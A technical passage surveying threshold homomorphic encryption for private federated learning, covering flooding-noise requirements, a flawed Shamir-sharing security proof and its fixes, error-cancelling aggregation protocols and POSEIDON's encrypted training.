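Suppose the coefficients of the three hospitals' keys and encryption randomness are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the encryption errors have the usual standard deviation of 3.2. The error in a fresh threshold ciphertext then has a standard deviation of about 580, compared with a worst case of nearly a million. For the sum of three such ciphertexts, the standard deviation is about 1,000 and the worst case is almost three million. If the hospitals could base their noise on the typical error instead of the worst case, they would keep about 11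 more bits of precision.

Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, analysed a more drastic reduction. They asked how hard it would be to recover the key with the best known attacks when the noise is far below the level required for a proof. They tested three amounts, which they describe by variance, the square of the standard deviation:

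- Noise with the same variance as the ciphertext error costs about one bit of precision.
- Noise with 100 times that variance is ten times as wide as the error and costs a little over three bits.
- Noise whose variance is multiplied by the number of decryptions costs about seven bits for the 12,800 decryptions in the hospital example.

Each decryption gives an attacker an approximate equation for the key. Bergamaschi and colleagues calculated how much many such equations would help an attacker who guesses parts of the key, uses lattice algorithms, or combines the two. The direct calculation took about a week on a supercomputer for polynomials with only 256 coefficients and 16 decryptions, which made it too slow for real parameters. So they derived formulas that quickly estimate the result for polynomials with up to 131,072 coefficients.

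These estimates are meant to show how quickly security falls as decryptions accumulate. A group could decide that losing 10 or 15 bits, starting from 256, is acceptable and replace its keys before it loses more. Bergamaschi and colleagues do not recommend a particular noise level. They considered only known attacks, so a better attack could lower the estimates, whereas the 2022 rule limits what any attacker can learn from the noisy results.

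The smaller noise is justified only under strict conditions. In the model that Bergamaschi and colleagues use, honest parties create all the keys and ciphertexts, and the inputs to each computation are fresh and independent. Nobody uses a ciphertext in more than one computation. The attacker may later see a party's entire internal state, including its encryption randomness, but cannot choose the computations in response to what it learns.

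A training system could break these conditions by accident, for example if a hospital drops out and the server reuses the ciphertexts it already has to retry the round. To avoid this, the hospitals would have to encrypt their updates again for each attempt. They also need a way to confirm that the server added the right ciphertexts. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. For a plain sum, a public transcript would also work.

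Bergamaschi and colleagues expect their results to apply to threshold schemes too, since decryption shares expose the same kind of error. They studied fresh ciphertexts and two types of computation that include multiplication, none of which exactly matches federated averaging. A sum of fresh ciphertexts is closest to the first case, but its error is larger and comes from several participants. Someone would have to repeat the estimate for that sum before relying on it.

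According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, judging how easy an attack would be in practice requires a concrete model of the attacker and the system. An application-aware guarantee provides such a model, but the guarantee no longer applies if the participants use the same keys for something else.

### What the libraries do

In 2022, the main libraries handled this problem in different ways for ordinary single-key CKKS. According to Li and colleagues, HElib by default added noise the same size as its error bound, which is more than 40 bits less than their rule requires at s = 64. HEAAN let users choose the amount of noise, Lattigo let them choose how coarsely to round a result before sharing it, and PALISADE used dynamic estimation. Guo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Microsoft's SEAL still does not allow users to share decrypted results.

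Lattigo's rounding can't protect a threshold scheme, where the shares themselves need noise. The version 5 default noise of 3.2 is many orders of magnitude smaller than CKKS requires, and Checri and colleagues recovered a threshold BFV key despite it.

OpenFHE adds flooding noise in its threshold versions of BFV and BGV. It also supports threshold CKKS, but the wide noise requires building the library for 128-bit numbers instead of the standard 64-bit. A group that uses threshold CKKS also has to choose parameters for its own computation, including an error bound and a limit on the number of decryptions under each key.

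## Threshold encryption with Shamir-shared keys: a security proof that failed

The noise rules so far assume that whoever decrypts adds up the decryption shares. This requires a share from every participant, so a single hospital with a broken connection can block the whole round. A group may therefore prefer a scheme in which any t of the N participants can decrypt. Such schemes usually multiply each share by a fraction before adding them. These fractions can stop flooding noise from hiding the ciphertext error, however wide the noise is.

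Boneh and colleagues published a scheme of this kind in 2018 with a simulation proof. In *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, Cho, Kim and Lee (2024) found an error in the proof. They also showed that, under certain conditions, a group one short of the threshold can collude to recover the secret key.

### A key as points on a line

Shamir sharing divides the key so that any t participants can decrypt. For t = 2, the key is the height of a straight line at position 0, and each participant's key share is its height at a different position. Two key shares determine the line, but a single one is consistent with every possible key. For larger t, a polynomial of degree t − 1 replaces the line.

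Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 5x. Hospitals A, B and C are at positions 1, 2 and 3, so their key shares are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by fixed numbers, called Lagrange coefficients, and adding the results:

| Hospitals | Lagrange coefficients | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and −1 | 2 × 12 − 17 = 7 |
| A and C | 3/2 and −1/2 | 3/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 22 = 7 |
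| B and C | 3 and −2 | 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7 |

The coefficients depend only on the participants' positions. For two participants at positions x_i and x_j, the coefficient of participant i is x_j / (x_j − x_i). With more participants, the coefficient is the product of such fractions, one for each other member of the decrypting group.

A real key contains thousands of numbers, and each is shared in the same way. Nobody has to reassemble the key to decrypt, because whoever combines the decryption shares can multiply them, rather than the key shares, by the Lagrange coefficients.

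### Why the noise needs scaling

Lattice schemes calculate with integers modulo q, where a fraction becomes an integer that is often very large. If q is 101, then 3/2 becomes 52, because 2 × 52 = 104, which equals 3 modulo 101.

This causes no trouble for exact shares. But if A adds noise of 1 to its decryption share, recombining with C turns the noise into 52, about half of q, which ruins the result. Noise of 2 becomes only 3, because the 2 cancels the denominator. A can therefore decrypt safely with C if its noise is always even.

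Larger groups have many possible denominators. Boneh and colleagues wanted each participant to be able to send its share without knowing who else would respond, so they multiplied all the noise by (N!)², which cancels every denominator that can occur. Here N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The factor is 36 for three hospitals and about 1.3 × 10^13, or 44 bits, for ten.

But scaled noise has gaps that can expose the ciphertext error. If A's noise is always a multiple of 36 and the error is 5, their sum leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 36, no matter how wide the noise is. Boneh and colleagues therefore required an encryption scheme whose errors are also multiples of (N!)², and used the flooding lemma to argue that wide noise hides the error.

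### The step that fails

Suppose C colludes with the server, and A, which is honest, decrypts with C. A's noise is 36·e_A and the ciphertext error is 36·e, where e_A and e are integers. Recombination multiplies A's share by 3/2, so its noise becomes 54·e_A. The colluders can subtract C's noise and the decrypted message, which leaves

36·e + 54·e_A

In the simulation proof, the simulator has to produce A's share without access to e. It calculates the value at position 1 on the line from C's key share (position 3) and the correct result (position 0). The Lagrange coefficient for position 0 is now 2/3, so the simulated share lacks a term of 2/3 × 36·e, or 24·e.

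Boneh and colleagues omitted this coefficient from their proof, which makes the difference appear to be 36·e instead of 24·e. Noise in steps of 36 can hide 36·e, but it can hide 24·e only if e is a multiple of 3.

The colluders can tell a simulated run from a real one by removing the message and C's noise, then checking whether what is left is a multiple of 54. It always is in a simulated run, but in a real run it is only when e is a multiple of 3. The simulation therefore fails, and wider noise does not fix it, because the noise still changes in steps of the same size.

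### When colluders can recover the key

In this example, the colluders learn the remainder when e is divided by 3. In a larger group, they can learn the remainder for a much larger divisor. If that divisor exceeds the range of possible errors, the remainder identifies the error exactly. Once the colluders know enough errors, they can solve linear equations for the key, as in the attacks on CKKS.

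Cho and colleagues give conditions under which t − 1 colluders succeed with probability at least 1/2. Let B be the largest possible size of e, the ciphertext error without its factor of (N!)². If the colluders have a decryption share from one honest participant for each ciphertext, the condition is

B ≤ N^(0.7·t / log₂ t)

If they have shares of the same ciphertext from several honest participants, the condition becomes

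√(t + 1)·B ≤ N^(0.4·t), with 2t ≤ N

Extra shares help an attacker because each contains new noise but the ciphertext error stays the same. A colluding server could easily get extra shares in training, because it receives more than it needs to decrypt if all the participants are online and respond.

With 100 participants and a threshold of 50, one honest share per ciphertext is enough if B is at most about 2^41. With several shares, this limit rises to about 2^130. The worst-case error in the earlier three-hospital example was nearly 2^20. Neither condition includes the width of the flooding noise.

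For a small consortium of ten hospitals with a threshold of five, the formulas give limits of only about 32 and 40, far below a realistic error. The theorem therefore does not imply that colluders could recover such a group's key, although the simulation proof fails for small groups too.

These limits are rough because they depend on which participants collude. In the three-hospital example, C learns the remainder of e after division by 3, but A would learn nothing in C's place because its position is 1. Cho and colleagues estimated the average case by calculating the limits for many random groups of colluders among 50, 100 and 150 participants, which is why they call the theorem heuristic. They do not report recovering a key from a working system.

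### The proposed correction and existing libraries

Cho and colleagues propose making the ciphertext error a multiple of (N!)⁴ while leaving the factor in the noise at (N!)². For three hospitals, the error is then a multiple of 1,296, which is 24 × 54, so noise in steps of 54 can hide it if the noise is wide enough. The original method of proof then works again.

The correction makes ciphertexts larger. The error and the noise that hides it both grow by another factor of (N!)², which adds about 44 bits to the modulus q for ten participants and about 1,050 bits for a hundred.

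Cho and colleagues also argue that the corrected scheme would be insecure if developers built it with current libraries such as OpenFHE, HElib and SEAL. These libraries add encrypted values by adding the ciphertexts, which adds the errors as well. An attacker who can choose the computation can request so many additions that the error wraps around the modulus and loses its protective factor. The security definition allows this because it limits only the depth of a computation, and additions do not count towards it.

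The argument concerns a scheme that someone might build on top of the libraries' existing threshold functions, so it does not mean that the functions themselves are broken. A group that makes sure it decrypts only the agreed sum of its updates would never run such a computation.

As a countermeasure, Cho and colleagues recommend refreshing the error after every addition, either by bootstrapping or by modulus switching, which takes less computation. They acknowledge that this would make almost all applications much slower.

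### Later corrections

Boneh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but later researchers accept that the flaw is real. In his 2026 thesis, *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, Passelègue confirms that the 2018 choice of factors leads to the attack. He adds that Cho and colleagues did not provide a corrected analysis. They proposed new factors but only sketched why the old proof would then work.

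According to Passelègue, *Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption* (Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) handled this problem correctly. However, its analysis treats the Lagrange coefficients as ordinary fractions, while the scheme uses them modulo q, so the two do not quite match.

Passelègue also worked on a more complete correction with Changmin Lee, who had worked on the 2024 attack. *Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires an encryption scheme with specially scaled errors. Each participant instead multiplies by the protective factor when it computes its decryption share, so earlier additions cannot remove the factor as long as the error stays within its bound.

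This change is particularly useful for CKKS, which repeatedly rounds its ciphertexts during a computation to control their scale. The rounding errors are not multiples of any chosen factor, and Passelègue notes that this makes the older approach hard to adapt.

The new scheme also replaces the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on with powers of the polynomial variable x. The protective factor is then the smallest power of two that is at least the threshold t, so a threshold of 256 needs a factor of 256 instead of a huge factorial. The table shows how many bits the modulus needs for recombination with 512 participants, excluding the further bits needed for flooding noise.

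| Scheme | t = 12 | t = 256 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, with the newer analysis | 7,918 | 9,016 | 8,404 |
| Brakerski and colleagues | 396 | 640 | 884 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81 | 438 | 86 |

In the newest of these schemes, the overhead is largest when the threshold t is half the group size, at roughly 0.84 bits per participant plus smaller terms. A group near that point can sometimes reduce the overhead by adding virtual participants whose key shares are public. If the group adds c virtual participants and raises the threshold from t to t + c, decryption still requires t real participants.

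*Revisiting Shamir Secret Sharing for Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) also reduces the size of the factors, and its modulus grows as t·log(N/t²) instead of N. In the paper's tests with 64 participants, each algorithm took less than 0.2 seconds.

### Agreeing in advance who will decrypt

Much of this difficulty comes from letting participants respond without knowing who else will. Mouchet and colleagues consider this more than encrypted federated learning usually needs. In their t-of-N scheme, the participants first establish which t of them will decrypt. Each multiplies by its Lagrange coefficient before adding noise:

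h_i = λ_i·c1·s_i + e_i

Here λ_i is the Lagrange coefficient and s_i is the key share. Whoever combines the decryption shares only adds them, so no fraction multiplies the noise.

This avoids the problem Cho and colleagues found, but *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) describes efficient key-recovery attacks on the scheme and on a 2024 scheme by Mouchet and others. The paper's security model covers a common situation in training, in which A and B agree to decrypt but B goes offline before sending its share. A then decrypts the same ciphertext with C, so A has sent two shares of it, each for a different group.

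Colin de Verdière and colleagues repair this with masks. Each pair of participants has secret keys that let both compute the same random-looking values for a given ciphertext and decrypting group. One adds these values to its share and the other subtracts them, so the masks cancel only if the whole agreed group responds. If B goes offline, A's first share contains a mask that nobody can remove without B's secrets.

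Passelègue estimates that a participant needs only about 2 milliseconds of computation per group member to generate the masks for one decryption share. Each participant still has to add flooding noise, and the published scheme assumes that a trusted party distributes the keys.

### Key shares that only need adding

The result by Cho and colleagues does not affect schemes in which all participants must take part in decryption. In those schemes the key is the sum of the key shares, so every recombination coefficient is 1 and the noise needs no scaling. These schemes include the one by Asharov and colleagues, the 2021 scheme by Mouchet and colleagues, and xMK-CKKS in its original form. They still need enough flooding noise, because the key-recovery attacks described earlier do not depend on Lagrange coefficients.

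A t-of-N scheme can avoid fractions too. Boneh and colleagues' 2018 paper also proposed a version with 0/1-valued linear sharing, in which each participant holds several pieces of the key. Any t participants can select pieces that add up to the whole key, so each piece has a coefficient of 0 or 1. The attack by Cho and colleagues does not apply to this version.

With three hospitals and a threshold of two, a dealer could split the key into two random pieces separately for each pair: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each hospital would hold two pieces. With ten hospitals and a threshold of five, each would hold 126 pieces, one for every group of five it belongs to. If the hospitals did not know who else would respond, each would have to send 126 decryption shares for every ciphertext.

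More compact methods exist for large groups, but Passelègue reports that even the best needs shares whose size grows as N^4.3, which he considers impractical for a group of about a hundred. With Shamir sharing, each participant's key share is no larger than the key itself.

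## Private averaging with large noise, cancelled noise or no flooding

When every participant takes part in decryption and the key shares simply add up, the flooding noise needs no scaling, but it must still be far wider than the ciphertext error. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, first presented at a conference in 2024, works out the overhead this adds for a group that only averages updates. In September 2026, the same three researchers published a protocol that cancels the ciphertext error, so the group no longer needs wide noise to hide it.

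### What flooding costs

The 2024 study uses the threshold scheme by Mouchet and colleagues. It follows the recommendation of Checri and colleagues to set the noise variance to 2^λ times the variance of the ciphertext error. For a security level of λ = 128 bits, the noise bound is therefore 2^64 times the error bound.

With L participants and n coefficients per polynomial, the error in the sum is at most

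B_ct = L·B·(2nL + 1)

where B is the largest error that encryption adds (19.2 in the study, or six times the usual standard deviation). The first L comes from adding L ciphertexts. The L in brackets comes from the joint key, which is itself a sum of L keys. Flooding noise from every participant raises the limit to

B_total = (1 + L·2^(λ/2))·B_ct

For three hospitals using polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, the noise increases from about 2^21.4 to 2^87. The modulus q has to leave room for the noise as well as the result, so every coefficient becomes about 66 bits longer.

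The study compares BFV and CKKS at two levels of precision, using an update of 1,638,400 weights. The update would take 6.6 MB without encryption, at 32 bits per weight. The moduli determine the encrypted sizes in the table.

| Setting | Scheme | Smallest modulus | Modulus used | Encrypted update | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 bits, 16 participants | BFV | 232 bits | 240 bits | 98 MB | 3.9 s |
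| 45 bits, 16 participants | CKKS | 238 bits | 240 bits | 98 MB | 3.9 s |
| 60 bits, 32 participants | BFV | 280 bits | 300 bits | 123 MB | 8.7 s |
| 60 bits, 32 participants | CKKS | 259 bits | 270 bits | 111 MB | 8.0 s |

Checri and colleagues had expected flooding to harm CKKS more than BFV, because the noise stays in a CKKS result while BFV rounds it away. In these tests, CKKS needed a slightly larger modulus than BFV at 45 bits and a smaller one at 60 bits.

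The reason is that BFV needs room for the noise too. If each coefficient can hold t different whole numbers, BFV decrypts correctly when

q > 2t·B_total + t²

For CKKS with results scaled to stay below 1, the condition is

q > 2·B_total·(P + 1)

where P is the precision, for example 2^45 for 45 bits. At equal precision, t = P and both conditions come to about 2·P·B_total. A group using CKKS can keep its precision by increasing the scale factor Δ along with the noise. A group using BFV has to space its whole numbers further apart by the same amount.

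The t² term gives CKKS an advantage at very high precision. It arises because q/t is usually not a whole number, so BFV has to round the spacing between encoded values. Once t is larger than about 2·B_total, each extra bit of precision adds two bits to the modulus in BFV but only one in CKKS. A version of BFV that divides by the rounded spacing at decryption avoids this extra growth.

These conditions explain why the two schemes perform similarly, but not the exact figures in the table. With the study's parameters, both schemes should need about 141 bits in the first setting and 159 in the second, far fewer than the study reports.

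### A protocol that cancels the error

Under a joint public key, the participants have to hide the ciphertext error because they can't subtract it during decryption. The error depends partly on the public key's error and on the joint secret key, and no participant knows either.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues therefore use no public key. Each participant encrypts under its own secret key, and the only error in its fresh ciphertext is one it picked itself. It stores this error and subtracts it during decryption.

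For hospitals A, B and C, a round works as follows:

1. **Setup.** Each hospital draws a secret key with small coefficients: s_A, s_B or s_C. The hospitals also create random polynomials r_A, r_B and r_C that add up to zero modulo q. To do this, each hospital splits zero into three random pieces, keeps one and sends the others over private channels. It then adds up the pieces it holds. In a toy version with q = 101, the totals could be 40, 75 and 87, which add up to 202, or zero modulo 101.
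2. **Encryption.** All three hospitals use the same public random polynomial a, which they can generate from a shared seed. Hospital A draws a small error e_A, stores it, and sends the server b_A = −a·(s_A + r_A) + e_A + Δm_A. Hospitals B and C do the same with their own values.
3. **Addition.** The server adds b_A, b_B and b_C to get b. The r terms cancel, leaving b = −a·(s_A + s_B + s_C) + (e_A + e_B + e_C) + Δ(m_A + m_B + m_C).
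4. **Decryption.** Hospital A draws new small noise f_A and sends the share h_A = a·s_A − e_A + f_A. With the matching shares from B and C, any hospital that has b can compute b + h_A + h_B + h_C = Δ(m_A + m_B + m_C) + (f_A + f_B + f_C).

New noise replaces the original errors and is no wider than an ordinary encryption error, whatever the security level. For three hospitals, it is at most 3 × 19.2, or about 58, compared with 2^87 under flooding.

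The hospitals can also let the server receive the result, for example at the end of training. The shares don't depend on the combined ciphertext, so the hospitals can compute them in advance.

### Why the updates stay hidden

In CDKS, the server can read A's update by adding A's decryption share to one half of A's fresh ciphertext. Here, the same addition gives

b_A + h_A = Δm_A − a·r_A + f_A

The key s_A and the stored error e_A cancel, but r_A remains. The server doesn't have r_A, and the term −a·r_A + f_A looks random under the ring-learning-with-errors assumption. Without the r polynomials, the server would get Δm_A + f_A, and the protocol would have the same flaw as CDKS.

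The r polynomials serve the same purpose as the masks in SMHE, but unlike SMHE, this protocol removes the ciphertext error from the total. The shared polynomial a and the r polynomials come from a 2023 scheme by Pedrouzo-Ulloa and others. That scheme leaves the error in the sum, so the participants need larger ciphertexts.

If C colludes with the server, they know r_C and can work out r_A + r_B, but not r_A or r_B separately. If B joins them, they can calculate r_A and read A's update. The sum reveals A's update anyway once everyone else colludes.

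In that case the colluders also learn f_A, because they know the sum and everyone else's noise. In a flooded threshold scheme, only the honest participant's wide noise would still hide the ciphertext error. Here, removing f_A from A's share leaves a·s_A − e_A. Finding s_A from this is still a ring-learning-with-errors problem, because e_A remains secret.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues give a simulation proof against a semi-honest adversary that controls the server and all participants but one. The proof treats each hospital's fresh ciphertext and decryption share together, which is the combination that exposes updates in CDKS. It limits the adversary's advantage in one round to

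6 · L · (ciphertexts per update) · ε

where ε is the best advantage anyone can have in telling one ring-learning-with-errors sample from random. For three hospitals with 128 ciphertexts each, the factor in front of ε is 2,304. The formula has no term for flooding noise.

The proof requires a new polynomial a for every ciphertext under the same key, including in later rounds. If A used the same a twice, anyone could subtract one ciphertext from the other, which would remove the key term and leave the difference between the two messages plus a small error.

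### Savings in size and time

The protocol makes ciphertexts smaller in two ways. Everyone can generate the polynomial *a* from the seed, so a participant sends one polynomial per ciphertext instead of two. The modulus can also be smaller because it no longer needs room for flooding noise.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculate that, for polynomials of the same length, ciphertexts under the joint-key scheme with flooding are about 8 times as large at roughly 20 bits of precision. The ratio is 13 to 16 at very low precision and falls to about 3.3 at 128 bits, where the result itself takes up much of the modulus in both schemes.

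In practice, a smaller modulus also allows shorter polynomials at the same security level. The researchers implemented both protocols with Lattigo and timed them on a single processor thread, with 32 participants and random updates of 16,384,000 weights. The times cover one participant's encryption, the server's addition and the joint decryption, but not data transfer. The update sizes again follow from the parameters.

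| | BFV, flooding | CKKS, flooding | BFV, cancelled error | CKKS, cancelled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20 bits | 20 bits | 21 bits | 30 bits |
| Coefficients per polynomial | 8,192 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Modulus | 120 bits | 120 bits | 42 bits | 42 bits |
| Encrypted update | 492 MB | 492 MB | 86 MB | 86 MB |
| Encryption | 6.45 s | 12.61 s | 2.56 s | 2.53 s |
| Addition | 2.44 s | 3.13 s | 1.42 s | 1.43 s |
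| Joint decryption | 28.76 s | 37.29 s | 2.13 s | 2.34 s |
| Reported total | 37.65 s | 53.03 s | 6.12 s | 6.35 s |

Cancelling the error made the computation about six times as fast with BFV and eight times as fast with CKKS. Most of the time saved is in joint decryption, where participants no longer have to generate random numbers too large for a 64-bit machine word.

CKKS also gets more precision than BFV from the same 42-bit modulus. With so little noise, the t² term in the BFV condition starts to dominate at about 10 bits of precision instead of about 98. The gap grows with a 92-bit modulus, where CKKS gets 80 bits of precision and BFV gets 46. But at 80 bits, CKKS took 17 seconds in total because the software had to convert results that no longer fit in one machine word.

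Setup is slower than with a joint key because every participant exchanges random polynomials with every other. It still took each participant less than 0.75 seconds in a group of 512, so a group could repeat it every round.

### Limits of error cancellation

The protocol can compute only sums and averages, including averages with public weights, so a group that needs to multiply encrypted values during training cannot use it. After a multiplication, the error in a ciphertext depends on other participants' messages and errors, so no participant could work out their own part of it.

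Each participant has to store one small error per weight until the end of the round and guard these errors as carefully as its key, because the encryption is secure only while they stay secret.

The proof covers only semi-honest parties, and the protocol includes no check that would catch a false share or a harmful update.

Every participant also has to complete the round. If hospital C drops out after setup, r_A and r_B don't add up to zero, so A and B cannot decrypt the sum of their updates. They have to create new r polynomials and encrypt again. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest running the setup in every round for groups whose membership changes. This handles a participant who is absent at the start, but one who leaves partway through still blocks the round.

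### Removing the error after any computation

Other designs avoid flooding without requiring anyone to store an error. The decrypting parties jointly calculate the error in the final ciphertext and subtract it before anyone sees the result. This also works after multiplications, but the parties have to exchange more messages.

*Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls its method "mask-then-open". To illustrate, suppose a scheme encodes whole numbers as multiples of 1,000 and calculates modulo 10,000. If the encrypted number is 7 and the ciphertext error is 3, the unrounded value is 7,003. After applying their key shares, the three hospitals hold 2,518, 9,240 and 5,245, which add up to 17,003, or 7,003 modulo 10,000.

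1. Each hospital keeps only the last three digits of its number: 518, 240 and 245. These add up to 1,003, or 3 modulo 1,000, so the hospitals now hold shares of the error.
2. The hospitals have already prepared shares of a random number r between 0 and 999, which none of them knows. Say r is 641. Each adds its share of r to its share of the error, and together they reveal the total, 644. Since r could be any number in the range, this tells them nothing about the error.
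3. They subtract r from 644 without revealing it, using a second set of shares of r modulo 10,000. This gives them shares of 3 modulo 10,000.
4. Each subtracts its share of the error from its original number. Together they reveal exactly 7,000, which decodes to 7.

The method occasionally fails. If r is 998, then r plus the error is 1,001, which the hospitals see as 1. They then calculate the error as 1 − 998 = −997 and get a result of 8,000 instead of 7,000. The chance of failure in this example is 3 in 1,000. With the parameters that Hu and colleagues use, it is about 2^−30.

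A 2^−30 chance of failure is small for one decryption but less so for training, which requires many. The security level is also about 30 bits, and such bounds add up over repeated decryptions. For 2^20 values per round, the upper limit on leakage is about 1 in 1,000 per round, or 1 in 10 over a hundred rounds. Hu and colleagues also describe an extension that makes failures rarer.

*High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues, 2025) prevents this kind of failure by adding a secret comparison. In the second case above, the hospitals see 1, which is smaller than r. This can happen only if the total passed 1,000, so they add 1,000 back and get the correct error, 1 − 998 + 1,000 = 3.

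The hospitals must make this comparison without revealing r. They split the numbers into short blocks of digits and compare each pair of blocks using secret-shared tables prepared in advance. They then combine the answers using another table. The hospitals learn only the rounded result, as if a trusted party held the key and decrypted for them.

The protocol does not check whether a ciphertext is safe to decrypt. Zyskind and colleagues stress that a complete system must decrypt only well-formed ciphertexts, because otherwise an attacker could easily learn the key from the decrypted results. The system must also keep the ciphertext error within its limit, because the 2024 attacks on exact schemes need only rounded results, some correct and some wrong.

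*Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE* (Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to avoid flooding, based on a threshold encryption scheme that supports addition.

### Speed and trust

Both designs target TFHE and similar schemes, and both papers compare their design's speed with that of Noah's Ark, an earlier threshold system for TFHE that uses flooding.

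In Ajax, two parties on a fast local network took 0.9 milliseconds per ciphertext, including preparation, averaged over 20,000 ciphertexts. Noah's Ark takes about 242 milliseconds. On a slower connection with a 100-millisecond delay, Ajax took 5.4 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because Noah's Ark withstands malicious parties if they make up less than a third of the group.

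Ajax, as tested, assumes semi-honest parties. A majority must not collude while the group creates its keys. During decryption, all but one of the decrypting parties may collude.

The protocol by Zyskind and colleagues can run on different forms of secret sharing, and the choice determines whom the parties must trust. The version they tested is secure even if all parties but one are malicious, although a malicious party can stop the decryption. With four parties, one decryption took 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 316 for Noah's Ark. The parties could complete about 64,000 decryptions per second, which the paper describes as roughly 20,000 times the throughput of Noah's Ark. The comparison assumes that Noah's Ark processes one ciphertext at a time on each machine.

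These figures leave out preparation, which uses the most resources. Preparing for one decryption requires about 4.5 MB of communication per party. The tests used ciphertexts that each hold one bit. Decrypting 2^20 such values would take about 16 seconds, but each party would first have to exchange about 4.7 terabytes. A version for semi-honest parties could use far fewer resources.

Ajax would need about 15 minutes for the same number of values, each up to four bits long. The averaging protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues decrypts nearly 16 times as many values, at much higher precision, in about two seconds of computation. At these speeds, the general designs therefore have little advantage for a group that only averages updates.

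### Whether they work with CKKS

The general designs could be more useful for training that multiplies encrypted values, but such training often uses CKKS. Hu and colleagues state that their approach also applies to BGV, BFV and CKKS. This is plausible for key generation, because the keys of all these schemes consist of the same kind of samples, but the decryption method is harder to transfer.

Both decryption methods rely on a clear boundary between the message and the error. In the example, the message is a multiple of 1,000, so the last three digits can only be error. In CKKS, the value 7,003 could encode 7.003 with no error or 7.001 with an error of 2. If the hospitals removed the last three digits, they would also lose part of the answer.

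The organisations could round the result to fewer digits. Li and Micciancio suggested this for ordinary CKKS, and a threshold group could do it through a joint calculation before anyone sees the combined value. But a CKKS result can fall anywhere, including close to the point where rounding switches from one value to the next. Near that point, the ciphertext error determines the rounded answer, so the answer reveals something about the error.

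To make this rare enough, the gap between rounded values would have to be far larger than the error, which could enlarge the modulus about as much as flooding does. Neither paper analyses this case or reports a test with CKKS, so groups that train with CKKS still depend on flooding noise unless they only need averages.

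## POSEIDON and HE-OFT: joint training and fine-tuning under multiparty CKKS

In federated averaging, every participant sees the new model after each round. A group that wants to keep the model secret from its own members has to do some of the machine learning on encrypted values, which requires multiplication as well as addition. *Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) presented a system in which any number of organisations can train a neural network while its weights stay encrypted. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, October 2026) uses the same kind of encryption with much larger pretrained models. Participants do all the training without encryption and combine only the final layer.

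Both systems use the CKKS version of the threshold scheme by Mouchet and colleagues, and both decrypt very little. The participants mostly use their key shares to refresh ciphertexts that can't support further computation and to pass encrypted answers to a single recipient. The messages they send for this depend on their secret keys, so these messages need noise or masks, as decryption shares do.

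### Training with encrypted weights

In POSEIDON, each hospital keeps its patients' records unencrypted on its own machines. The model's weights exist only as ciphertexts under the joint public key. A round of training works as follows:

1. One hospital sends the encrypted weights to the others.
2. Each hospital runs some of its records through the encrypted network and compares the encrypted predictions with the correct answers. From this it computes an encrypted gradient, which describes how each weight should change.
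3. The hospitals add up their encrypted gradients, and the first hospital uses the sum to adjust the encrypted weights.

Nobody decrypts the gradients, their sum or the weights, even after training ends. To use the model, someone encrypts an input under the joint key and one hospital runs it through the network. All the hospitals then help convert the encrypted prediction so that only the person who sent the input can read it. The security proof assumes semi-honest participants and allows all but one of them to collude.

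CKKS can only add and multiply, but neural networks also use nonlinear functions between their layers. POSEIDON replaces these with polynomial approximations, which makes the model slightly less accurate.

Sav and colleagues tested the system with ten participants on the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 55,000 weights. Training took about an hour and a half and reached 89.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.8 per cent for a participant training alone and 92.1 per cent for ordinary training on the pooled data.

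Larger tasks would take much longer. Sav and colleagues extrapolated from smaller measurements that training with 50 participants would need 175 hours on CIFAR-10 and 1,404 hours on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred categories instead of ten. In an unencrypted simulation, accuracy was 51.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 41.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.6 and 43.6 per cent for ordinary training on pooled data.

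Much of this overhead comes from protecting against so much collusion. In another test, three participants needed 73.1 hours to train a somewhat larger network on MNIST. FALCON, which splits the data among three servers, took 0.56 hours for the same task but assumes that a majority of the servers are honest.

### Collective refresh

Every CKKS multiplication uses up part of the modulus q, and after several multiplications too little remains for another. POSEIDON's tests used ciphertexts with six levels, and each multiplication normally uses one. Training multiplies the same weights repeatedly, so the participants have to restore the modulus many times.

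A single party can refresh a ciphertext by bootstrapping, which is slow. In a threshold scheme, the participants can run a collective refresh instead. They decrypt a masked version of the value, then encrypt it again and remove the masks. Mouchet and colleagues designed the protocol for BFV, and Sav and colleagues adapted it to CKKS.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C need to refresh the ciphertext (c0, c1). Its remaining modulus is q_old, and the new ciphertext will have the larger modulus q_new. The hospitals agree on a public random polynomial a.

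1. Each hospital i draws a random mask M_i and two small errors, e_i and f_i.
2. It uses the mask in two shares, which it sends out together:

   h_i = c1·s_i + M_i + e_i (modulo q_old)

   g_i = −a·s_i − M_i + f_i (modulo q_new)

3. One of the parties adds c0 and the three h shares. The key terms cancel, which leaves the masked value Δm + M_A + M_B + M_C plus small errors. Everyone may see this value.
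4. The same party adds the three g shares to the masked value. The masks cancel, leaving −a·s + Δm plus small errors, where s is the joint secret key.

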